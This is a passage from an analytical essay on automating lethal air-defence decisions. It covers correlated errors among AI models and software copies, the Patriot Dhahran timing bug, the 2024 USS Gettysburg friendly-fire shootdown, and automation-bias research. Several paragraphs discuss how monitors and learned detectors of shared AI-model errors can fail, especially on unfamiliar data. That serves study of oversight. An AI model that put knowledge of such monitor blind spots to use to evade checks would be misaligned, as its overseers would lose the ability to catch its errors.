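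Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Les Hatton later found, like Knight and Leveson, that separately written programs did not fail independently, but he showed that running several could still make a system more reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with programs written by AI agents, in which majority voting among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also describes an experiment in which combining AI models gave less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

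Adding sources therefore removes errors, but multiplying their error rates together does not give the size of the benefit. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which Butler and Finelli wrote for NASA, argues that testing for it directly is also impractical at high reliability. To be 95 percent confident that joint failures happen less than once in a million encounters, a navy would need about 3 million encounters without a joint failure. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties during the 2003 study period, so reaching that number would take more than 70 such wars.

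### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

Armies rarely pay for several versions of a weapon's software, so batteries of the same type usually run the same program. One Patriot program had a timing fault that caused a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to track an Iraqi Scud on 25 February 1991. The Scud killed 28 people. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the error in the tracking calculation increased the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

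The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer used a number that was too small by about 0.000000095. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. As a result, the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Bad.Technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* gives the shift as 687 metres.

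If a second battery had run the same software and both crews had started their systems at the same time, both would have searched the same wrong place, so their agreement would not have shown that either was right. But if the second crew had restarted its system eight hours before the attack, its search area would have shifted by only about 55 metres. Two copies of a program can thus fail differently if they have been running for different lengths of time, although it would be unwise to rely on such luck.

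The Patriot had never faced a Scud before the war, and its designers did not expect it to run continuously for long periods. According to lecture slides from Michigan Tech (2009), a correction was available by 16 February, nine days before the attack, but the battery at Dhahran was still running the faulty version.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Machine learning could provide more variety, because several companies can each train a model to identify the same aircraft, but they may use much of the same data. Most public measurements of shared errors are of language models answering questions. These measurements are an imperfect guide to radar classifiers, but they show whether models from different makers fail independently.

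*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 percent. When both models were wrong, they were more likely to pick the same answer if they came from the same company. This was also true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

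Taking a majority vote among models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

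*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent opinions. If n judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.39 come to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. At that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6, so a panel cannot become reliable simply by growing.

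Choosing models from different makers helps somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models and gave a formula for how often both members of a pair accept the same false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The p₁p₂ term is the rate of joint errors expected by chance, and the other term is the additional joint errors from correlation. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims, and they rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, when the researchers read the same activity another way.

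These models were wrong so often that their errors would coincide fairly often by chance. The formula gives a different result for a defence system whose two classifiers each err 1 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut their joint errors from 0.37 to 0.27 percent. That reduction of about a quarter is worthwhile, but the remaining rate is still 27 times the 0.01 percent that independent classifiers would achieve.

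Retraining the same model provides little variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from one base model with different random starting points had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern among detectors of AI-generated images. The two versions with the same architecture were the least diverse pair, and errors were independent because of differences in architecture. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) is more encouraging about mixing models. Across 500 calculation problems, the correlations between five models ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so their failures overlapped only partly.

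For air defence, these results favour using different kinds of evidence, such as an IFF reply, a flight plan and a radio call from the pilot, over using several classifiers that all rely on speed and height. But even different sources can fail together if all their data passes through the same computer.

### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another. The Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and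 a crew that did not challenge its captain firmly enough.

The cruiser had spent little time with the ships and aircraft it was protecting. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew did not help plan the carrier's air strike on the Houthis that night. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a study of the redacted report by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, they had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

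Mode 5 IFF, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, had been failing for some time. The watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours the system failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody reported this to the group's commanders. The Link 16 connection was also unreliable, and went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT that evening, during the strike, according to Air Force Times.

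The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected, with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. Several hours later, people aboard the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, but some were still in the air, including two F/A-18Fs that had been refuelling other jets.

As these two jets approached the carrier, the crew in the cruiser's combat information center, which runs the ship's defences, were changing shifts. The incoming operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). A helicopter was also landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that an E-2D, a radar aircraft that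 extends the group's view, was having trouble with its radar. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

In Shukla's timeline, the crew detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. GMT and announced the first engagement a minute later. They fired again about 40 seconds after that. The leading jet was preparing to land, at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots. Its pilot and weapon systems officer thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The crew of the other jet, about five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then a missile heading towards them. The pilot accelerated with the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

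Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reported that the officer on watch for the group's commander still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

### What the investigators blamed

The investigators ruled that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". By contrast, a ship may have only seconds to stop a sea-skimming missile. The investigators also concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

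The crew had low awareness partly because they did not know how poor their information was. Air Force Times reports that investigators described the crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working as "expectation and false belief". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Some of the problems that night, such as the helicopter landing and the E-2D's radar trouble, were separate instances of bad luck. The false belief connected them, because operators who thought IFF was working had reason to treat the lack of a reply from an aircraft as a sign of danger.

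Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, has suggested a closer technical connection. He wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* for Station HYPO before the Navy released its findings, drawing on unnamed people who knew parts of the case. In his account, one computer program aboard the Gettysburg sometimes delayed three kinds of message: IFF replies, reports of friendly positions over Link 16, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions. If Eyer is right, these three nominally separate sources all depended on one faulty program, as in the arithmetic above. The public accounts of the investigation confirm the IFF and Link 16 problems, but not that a single program caused them.

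Eyer also writes that the system automatically sends a last IFF challenge before any launch and blocks the missile if a valid friendly reply comes back. If no reply reaches the system, the launch can proceed. The fault that hid the jet's identity from the crew could therefore also have disabled the check meant to catch their mistake. Designers could instead require proof that the target is hostile, but then an incoming missile with no transponder might get through while the ship waited for proof.

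### Would a machine have fired?

An automatic system with the same inputs might well have fired too. It would have had two unknown tracks closing on the ships soon after a missile attack, with no friendly reply from either. A rule to engage any such track would have produced the same launches, perhaps sooner, and perhaps a third. Software that read the stuck messages from the same program would have lacked the same information as the crew. The crew were a poor check on the machine because they depended on its picture.

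But the investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, and software might have used them better than tired people in the middle of a shift change. The leading jet was flying at about 150 metres per second and 600 metres above the sea, on its way to land on the carrier. Many anti-ship missiles fly faster and much lower. Software could have weighed these differences, tracked which aircraft had taken off and which had landed, and warned the crew that some were missing.

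Eyer provides the most promising evidence. He writes that one operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the cruiser reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew identified it as a missile. A computer that had stored the reply could have inferred that the new track might be the same aircraft. It would have had to match the two tracks across the gap, and a wrong match could have labelled an incoming missile as friendly.

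Other information existed only in people's heads or on voice radio. Eyer reports that people on the carrier knew throughout that the jet was friendly, and that at least one announced it on the air-defence circuit, though not forcefully enough to get through. Another operator aboard the cruiser had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck. A spoken warning might have reached the captain, but a machine that accepted only button presses would not have received it.

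The case therefore supports having a machine do more to compare evidence and keep track of what it has already identified. It gives less support to letting the machine fire, because the same improvements would have helped a captain decide not to fire. The public accounts also do not describe how Aegis would have behaved in this incident with its automatic firing mode on.

### Networks that monitor their own health

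A supporter of delegation can reply that machines should check themselves and hold fire when their information is poor. An aircraft carrier usually has many friendly aircraft nearby, so software could detect that too few of them are answering IFF challenges. It could also count lost messages on Link 16, compare radars with one another and show the next shift which systems are faulty, a warning the Gettysburg's new operators lacked.

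A missing IFF reply should count for less when the IFF is known to be faulty. Suppose that one contact in five is hostile and that enemies never answer. If friendly aircraft fail to answer 2 percent of the time, a silent contact has a 93 percent chance of being hostile. If a fault raises that failure rate to 60 percent, the chance falls to 29 percent. A system that monitored its reply rate could make this correction immediately, whereas a crew would have to know about the fault and remember it under pressure.

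A monitor can share the fault it is meant to detect. At Dhahran, a check that used the battery's own clock would have missed the timing error. Gorbett and colleagues tested a more general method on AI models, asking each one to judge two claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models each accept both claims, they must have made an error in common, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. If both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the method misses the shared error.

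Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that both models accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement up to 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On datasets it had not seen before, this fell to 64–66 percent. Combat is likely to produce unfamiliar data, so a learned monitor may give a defence less protection when it is most needed.

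Refusing to fire is also dangerous. With 11 IFF faults a day, a strict rule could have repeatedly shut down the Gettysburg's defences during real attacks, and sailors on the USS Stark died because their ship did not fire. An enemy who could degrade the network might use such a rule to disarm the ship. When IFF or the data link degrades, a more workable rule would let the system keep defending against objects that closely fit a missile's profile and return doubtful tracks to the crew. The crew would then have to make the hardest decisions with the worst information, so they would need to practise working without the network.

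The Gettysburg operated under command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. Shukla argues that this suits a force whose systems are all working, and that commanders should have tightened control once they knew IFF and Link 16 were unreliable. The group's commanders could not have fully done so, because the cruiser had not reported all its faults.

### What the Navy fixed

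The Navy found that the Gettysburg's IFF problem also affected other ships, including some that were not cruisers. A Navy official told TWZ and other reporters that it was "across the board". More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea. Officials said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. They said the software repairs were still under way in December 2025.

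The results are hard to judge from outside because the public version of the investigation leaves out many conclusions. Another senior official told Breaking Defense that the Navy could not be fully confident it had addressed everything that might go wrong, and pointed to a new Office of Warfighting Advantage, which is responsible for making sure training reflects the lessons of accidents.

If the fault was so widespread, many other ships had it and did not shoot down friendly jets. Their crews may have known about the fault, received a radio call in time or never met a friendly jet at the wrong moment. Nobody has published how often each of these happened, so it is unclear whether these ships avoided accidents through their crews' skill or through luck.

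### One crew's mistake and a flaw across a fleet

Crews vary more than copies of a program. The captains of the USS Vincennes and the USS Sides judged the same airliner differently. Copies of one program with the same settings and data would have given both ships the same answer. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that every unit running an AI model would repeat the model's errors, and contrasts this with the shootdown of the Tornado, which involved a single Patriot battery.

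Suppose 30 ships in a raid each meet one ambiguous friendly aircraft, and each has a 1 percent chance of firing on it. The average loss is 0.3 aircraft per raid whether the errors are independent or shared. With independent crews, three or more losses would occur in about one raid in 300. If all 30 ships run the same program, and it has a 1 percent chance of misjudging that type of aircraft, 99 raids in 100 would pass without a loss and in the other all 30 aircraft would be lost. A commander could stop the losses after the first one only if the encounters were far enough apart for somebody to realise what had happened.

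Human crews are not fully independent either, since they share schools, manuals and rules of engagement. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system. Still, people seem to vary more than current models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from air defence, and crews who train together may be more alike than members of the public who make forecasts.

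An important advantage of shared software is that one correction can reach every ship. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that by March 2024 the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already developed and installed updates for destroyers that were fighting off Houthi missiles and drones. A navy that finds a weakness in its crews' judgment has to retrain thousands of people, and then train their replacements. Over many years, a program that improves after each mistake could therefore cause fewer deaths than a series of new crews, even if it sometimes fails on several ships at once.

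That depends on the Navy finding the flaw before it causes many losses, and on the correction not introducing another. Eyer claims that the Navy rushed the program aboard the Gettysburg into service with significant faults and did not tell the crew about them. Installing an update on a few ships first would limit the damage from a bad one, but would leave the other ships with the old faults for longer. Small Wars Journal proposes that commanders in the field should also have clear authority to switch off a model that behaves erratically and return to manual procedures. A crew could do that only if it had kept up the skills to work without the model.

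## Automation bias and the worth of a human check

A crew that cannot work without the machine is a poor check on it. Supporters of delegation go further and argue that having a person review the machine's picture before the weapon fires adds delay and catches few errors. The delay is fairly easy to estimate, as the time budget for a ship under missile attack showed. Psychologists have also measured how many errors people catch, but mostly in students, volunteers and pilots rather than missile crews.

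### Omission, commission and justified trust

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss something because the machine did not flag it, as when a sailor overlooks a missile that the computer has not marked. In an error of commission, people act on a wrong prompt, as when an operator fires at a friendly jet because the screen labels it a missile.

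Complacency is a lapse of attention in which operators stop checking the instruments because the machine usually works. It leads to errors only when the machine is wrong. An attentive operator can still show automation bias by reading an instrument that contradicts the machine and believing the machine anyway.

Trust in a machine is justified when it matches the machine's record. If the machine's labels are right 99 times in 100 and the operator has no contrary evidence, following them is sensible, and the one error is bad luck. A wrong shot therefore proves automation bias only if the operator had evidence that should have prevented it. People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

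### Eighty students and a faulty aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

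Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. On average they guessed that the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when it was 94 percent reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, so their errors did not come from overrating it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

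These results support the premise even more strongly than the headline figures suggest. The aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events, and students using it alongside perfect instruments were right on 88.67. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but they also got about five events wrong when the aid was right.

Part of that loss arose because students had to press a button for every event, so a lapse counted against them even when the aid was right. If the aid had acted by itself unless a student stopped it, many of those lapses would have done no harm. But stopping a wrong action takes initiative, and these students usually did not resist a wrong instruction.

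### Pilots and other experts

Professional pilots made similar errors, and they are a better stand-in for a missile crew than students with ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers showed pilots a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots had five other indicators of fire to check. Aviation Today reported that nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the warning alone would not justify doing so. However, an airliner can keep flying after losing an engine, so obeying a false fire warning is a much less serious mistake than firing at a friendly aircraft.

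Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. An air-defence operator who watches dozens of tracks while talking on the radio works under these conditions.

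More recent research on AI advice has found less evidence of automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, who did unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Some studies did find bias among such experts, but their evidence was much weaker.

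That pattern suggests that people check a machine better when they know the subject and care about the result. Missile crews certainly care, but whether they know the subject well enough depends on their training. Hawley found that the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned drills instead of judgment.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Two experiments come closer to air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

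People with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

Changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice identifications, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, but those personnel have trained for the task. The results are therefore better evidence of how untrained people defer to a machine than of how a crew would check one.

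In May 2025 the researchers repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, the paper estimates that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

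The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was still being tested (4.6 percent). Young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behaviour is closer to justified trust, but it isn't clear whether their military training caused it. They were also better at the task from the start, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

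Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include trials in which the participant's first answer was already right. The number of trials is about what the design would produce for all the easier rounds with AI advice.

Cadets resemble crews more than the public does, but they were students taking a survey for a small course credit, and few had reason to know about air defence. Participants also made their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the machine's label first. The experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly a label influences a crew. They tested only errors of commission.

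### What a check is worth

Suppose that a machine wrongly flags 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, or 10 in 10,000. The number of errors left after a person reviews the flags is

errors left = machine's errors × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

If a system makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of them leaves 1, and a reviewer who catches 30 percent leaves 7. The weaker reviewer still spares three aircraft, so a check that misses most errors can be worth having.

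The worth of a human check also depends on how often the reviewer blocks a correct flag, letting an attacker through. A reviewer who rejected 30 percent of all flags at random would also catch 30 percent of the errors, but would let through 30 percent of the flagged attackers. The table compares a careful reviewer with a weak one in two situations, a quiet sky and a raid. The quiet sky uses the earlier example in which 1 track in 4,000 is hostile, and the raid is invented.

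| Reviewer | Quiet sky: 990 hostile and 3,999 harmless tracks flagged | Heavy raid: 99 hostile tracks and 1 friendly track flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of false flags, blocks 1% of correct ones | Spares 3,599 harmless tracks, lets 10 attackers through | Spares 0.9 on average, lets 1 attacker through |
| Catches 30% of false flags, blocks 5% of correct ones | Spares 1,200 harmless tracks, lets 50 attackers through | Spares 0.3 on average, lets 5 attackers through |

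The weak reviewer spares 24 harmless tracks for every attacker let through in the quiet sky. In the raid, the same reviewer lets through more than 16 attackers for every friendly aircraft spared, even before counting the delay. A commander could reasonably keep this reviewer on an ordinary day and switch to automatic fire during a heavy attack.

Making the machine more accurate can make the human check less effective. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that engineers cut the machine's false flags from 10 in 10,000 to 2, and that the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, goes from catching 90 percent of them to catching 30 percent. The number that get past the reviewer then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4, though without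 the reviewer it would be 2.

### A reviewer who sees only the screen

Reviewers can catch an error only if they have evidence of it and notice that evidence. Suppose the screen shows some sign of the mistake in 40 percent of false flags, and the operator notices that sign three times in four. The operator then catches 0.40 × 0.75 = 30 percent of the errors, the same share as the weak reviewer above. Perfect attention would raise this only to 40 percent, because the other 60 percent of mistakes look correct on the screen.

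A separate source of evidence raises that limit. If a radio link to air traffic control, for instance, gave the operator evidence against 95 percent of false flags, the same level of attention would catch 71 percent of them. Catching 90 percent would take both the extra evidence and near-perfect attention, so urging operators to be more vigilant would not be enough on its own.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and no IFF reply. Closer attention to the screen would have shown them nothing more, although the symbol might have changed if they had waited. On the Vincennes, the screen showed that the airliner was climbing, so closer attention could have corrected the crew's mistake.

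A second person at the same console can help watch the display but brings little new evidence. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for an MIT course, describes a Patriot crew in which one officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with track information and fires. Bertuccelli says the crew has 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target. They can also use information from radar aircraft and other outside sources, if these are working.

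Investigators do not always agree on whether an operator lacked evidence or attention. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report on the F/A-18 that Patriots shot down. The report found that the operator approved the machine's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That finding attributes the error to a lack of attention, but it is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account, in which the order was only to prepare the launchers. If Hawley is also right that the track was false from the start, scrutiny of the screen might have revealed little.

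### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a satellite system built to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

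Petrov had reasons beyond the satellite data to doubt the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because they could not have detected missiles so early in flight. An operator who knew only what the warning screen displayed would have had much less reason to doubt it.

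Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, so he was far from confident that it was false. His job was to report an attack, and others would have decided how to respond, so nobody can know whether a different report would have led to war. He also had several minutes to decide, more than most air defence crews get.

The outcome does not show that Petrov could tell a false warning from a real one. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. One caught error also does not show how often the same reasoning would have blocked a true alarm. Petrov contributed an idea about how wars begin that the system's designers had not put into it. Once somebody had thought of that idea, a programmer could have written a rule that treated a five-missile attack as suspicious.

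### Removing the check or repairing it

A supporter of delegation can argue that an operator who approves everything provides no check, so a force may as well remove the operator and save the seconds that approval takes. Removing the operator might even make the machine safer. Patriot's developers left known faults for operators to catch. Engineers who cannot count on an operator have to fix such faults themselves, and commanders may refuse to field a weapon if they can no longer blame its error rate on operators' training.

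The case for full automation is strongest where the task requires little judgment. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes full automation as often best for rigid tasks with a low chance of system failure, and contrasts these with decisions in changing environments. Shooting at a missile a mile away with a Phalanx gun is close to a rigid task, unlike operating a battery when many aircraft are returning overhead.

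A rival conclusion is that the human check should be improved by giving operators separate evidence, enough time to use it and training in how the machine fails. Students who worked without an aid caught 97 percent of the events that aided students often missed, so people were able to do the task, and the aid had changed how they did it. Skitka reached a similar conclusion and told Aviation Today that engineering the pilot out of the aircraft was not an option, because "You cannot program for every possible contingency."

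Both sides can accept the same experiments and still disagree about what is feasible. Training cannot make an individual approval useful when impact is five seconds away. The Vincennes's captain had more than three minutes, which was enough time to ask another ship's crew what they saw. Money and time for training are harder to find, and in 2017 Hawley still thought that the Army's courses were too short. If a force will never pay for a working check, the realistic choice is between a weak reviewer and none, and by the arithmetic above, the weak reviewer is often the better option when attackers are few.

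### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University report, compares the different ways the US Army and Navy have managed two similar systems, Patriot and Aegis. Each system can leave identification to the crew, identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by itself with a person able to stop it.

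Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Kahn and colleagues conclude that this default, the crews' drills and Patriot's success in 1991 had built automation bias into the organisation. Even in semi-automatic mode, when the decision was formally theirs, some crews confirmed engagements of misidentified tracks.

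The Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, and told crews who received no reply to get as many other units as possible to look at the contact, which would provide the separate evidence a reviewer needs. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual told crews to assume that the contact was an enemy, the same inference that Patriot's software made from a missing reply.

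The report uses the Vincennes to show that favouring human decisions also has dangers. It states that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, and the West Point study repeats this. But Admiral Crowe wrote in his 1988 endorsement that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew made a serious error in misreading a correct altitude, but they did not overrule a correct identification.

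The comparison helps explain how training and doctrine shape trust, but it can't establish which service's approach is safer. Each service had only a few accidents, and the public record does not include how many wrong labels their crews caught. Ships and land batteries also differ in their crews, surroundings and threats. The navy's sceptical doctrine evidently doesn't always keep crews from trusting automation too much. A month after the report appeared, the Gettysburg shot down an American jet, and investigators criticised its crew for relying too heavily on technology.

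### Which remedies work

Several obvious remedies failed in a second experiment that Skitka describes. It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a real co-pilot has other duties. The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the computer's instructions made no difference. Telling students that they had to verify every instruction made no statistically reliable difference.

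One form of training did help. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That is about a third fewer, but it is still 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and these students missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The result is a reason to doubt that a warning in a manual will be enough, although a short briefing to undergraduates is not a fair test of years of professional training.

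Practice with realistic failures is more promising, though less well tested. Bertuccelli noted in 2004 that Patriot's simulators did not train crews to deal with false targets. The Army has since added examples from Iraq to its courses, but no one has published a measurement of how many more false labels its crews now catch. A simple test would be to insert false labels into ordinary exercises without warning and count both the errors that operators catch and the real attackers they wrongly let through.

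Changes to the display could make checking quicker. A NASA presentation argues that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and that transparency, which helps people follow what the machine is doing, can reduce those problems. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, while designs that got people to verify the output independently worked best. A Patriot display might list the reasons for classifying an object as a missile, such as a steep descent and a missing IFF reply. The operator would then know that the computer had already counted the missing reply, and would not treat it as further confirmation.

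Crews also need to know when the machine changes. Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus, whose computers keep the aircraft within hard limits, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits. Both makers have strong safety records. But Boeing added software to the 737 Max without adequately explaining it to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular policy reviews as systems change. They did not test these recommendations, though their case studies make them plausible.

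The Army has also changed when people must decide. According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either manual or automatic mode, and they typically choose automatic. This requires a human decision where innocent aircraft are most likely to be present, and saves time against the threats that leave crews the least time to respond. But the machine's label still helps determine which rule applies. In 2003 Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so the same labels today would put both jets under the rule that permits automatic fire.

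## What lethal judgment requires beyond the facts

The last premise in the case for delegation is that the facts, once known, settle the decision to kill. To test this fairly, we have to imagine a system such as Patriot that never mislabels an object, because a supporter can blame every bad outcome from a real system on poor sensors. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the technology changes so fast that its current state is a weak basis for regulation, which is a practical reason to look beyond present machines.

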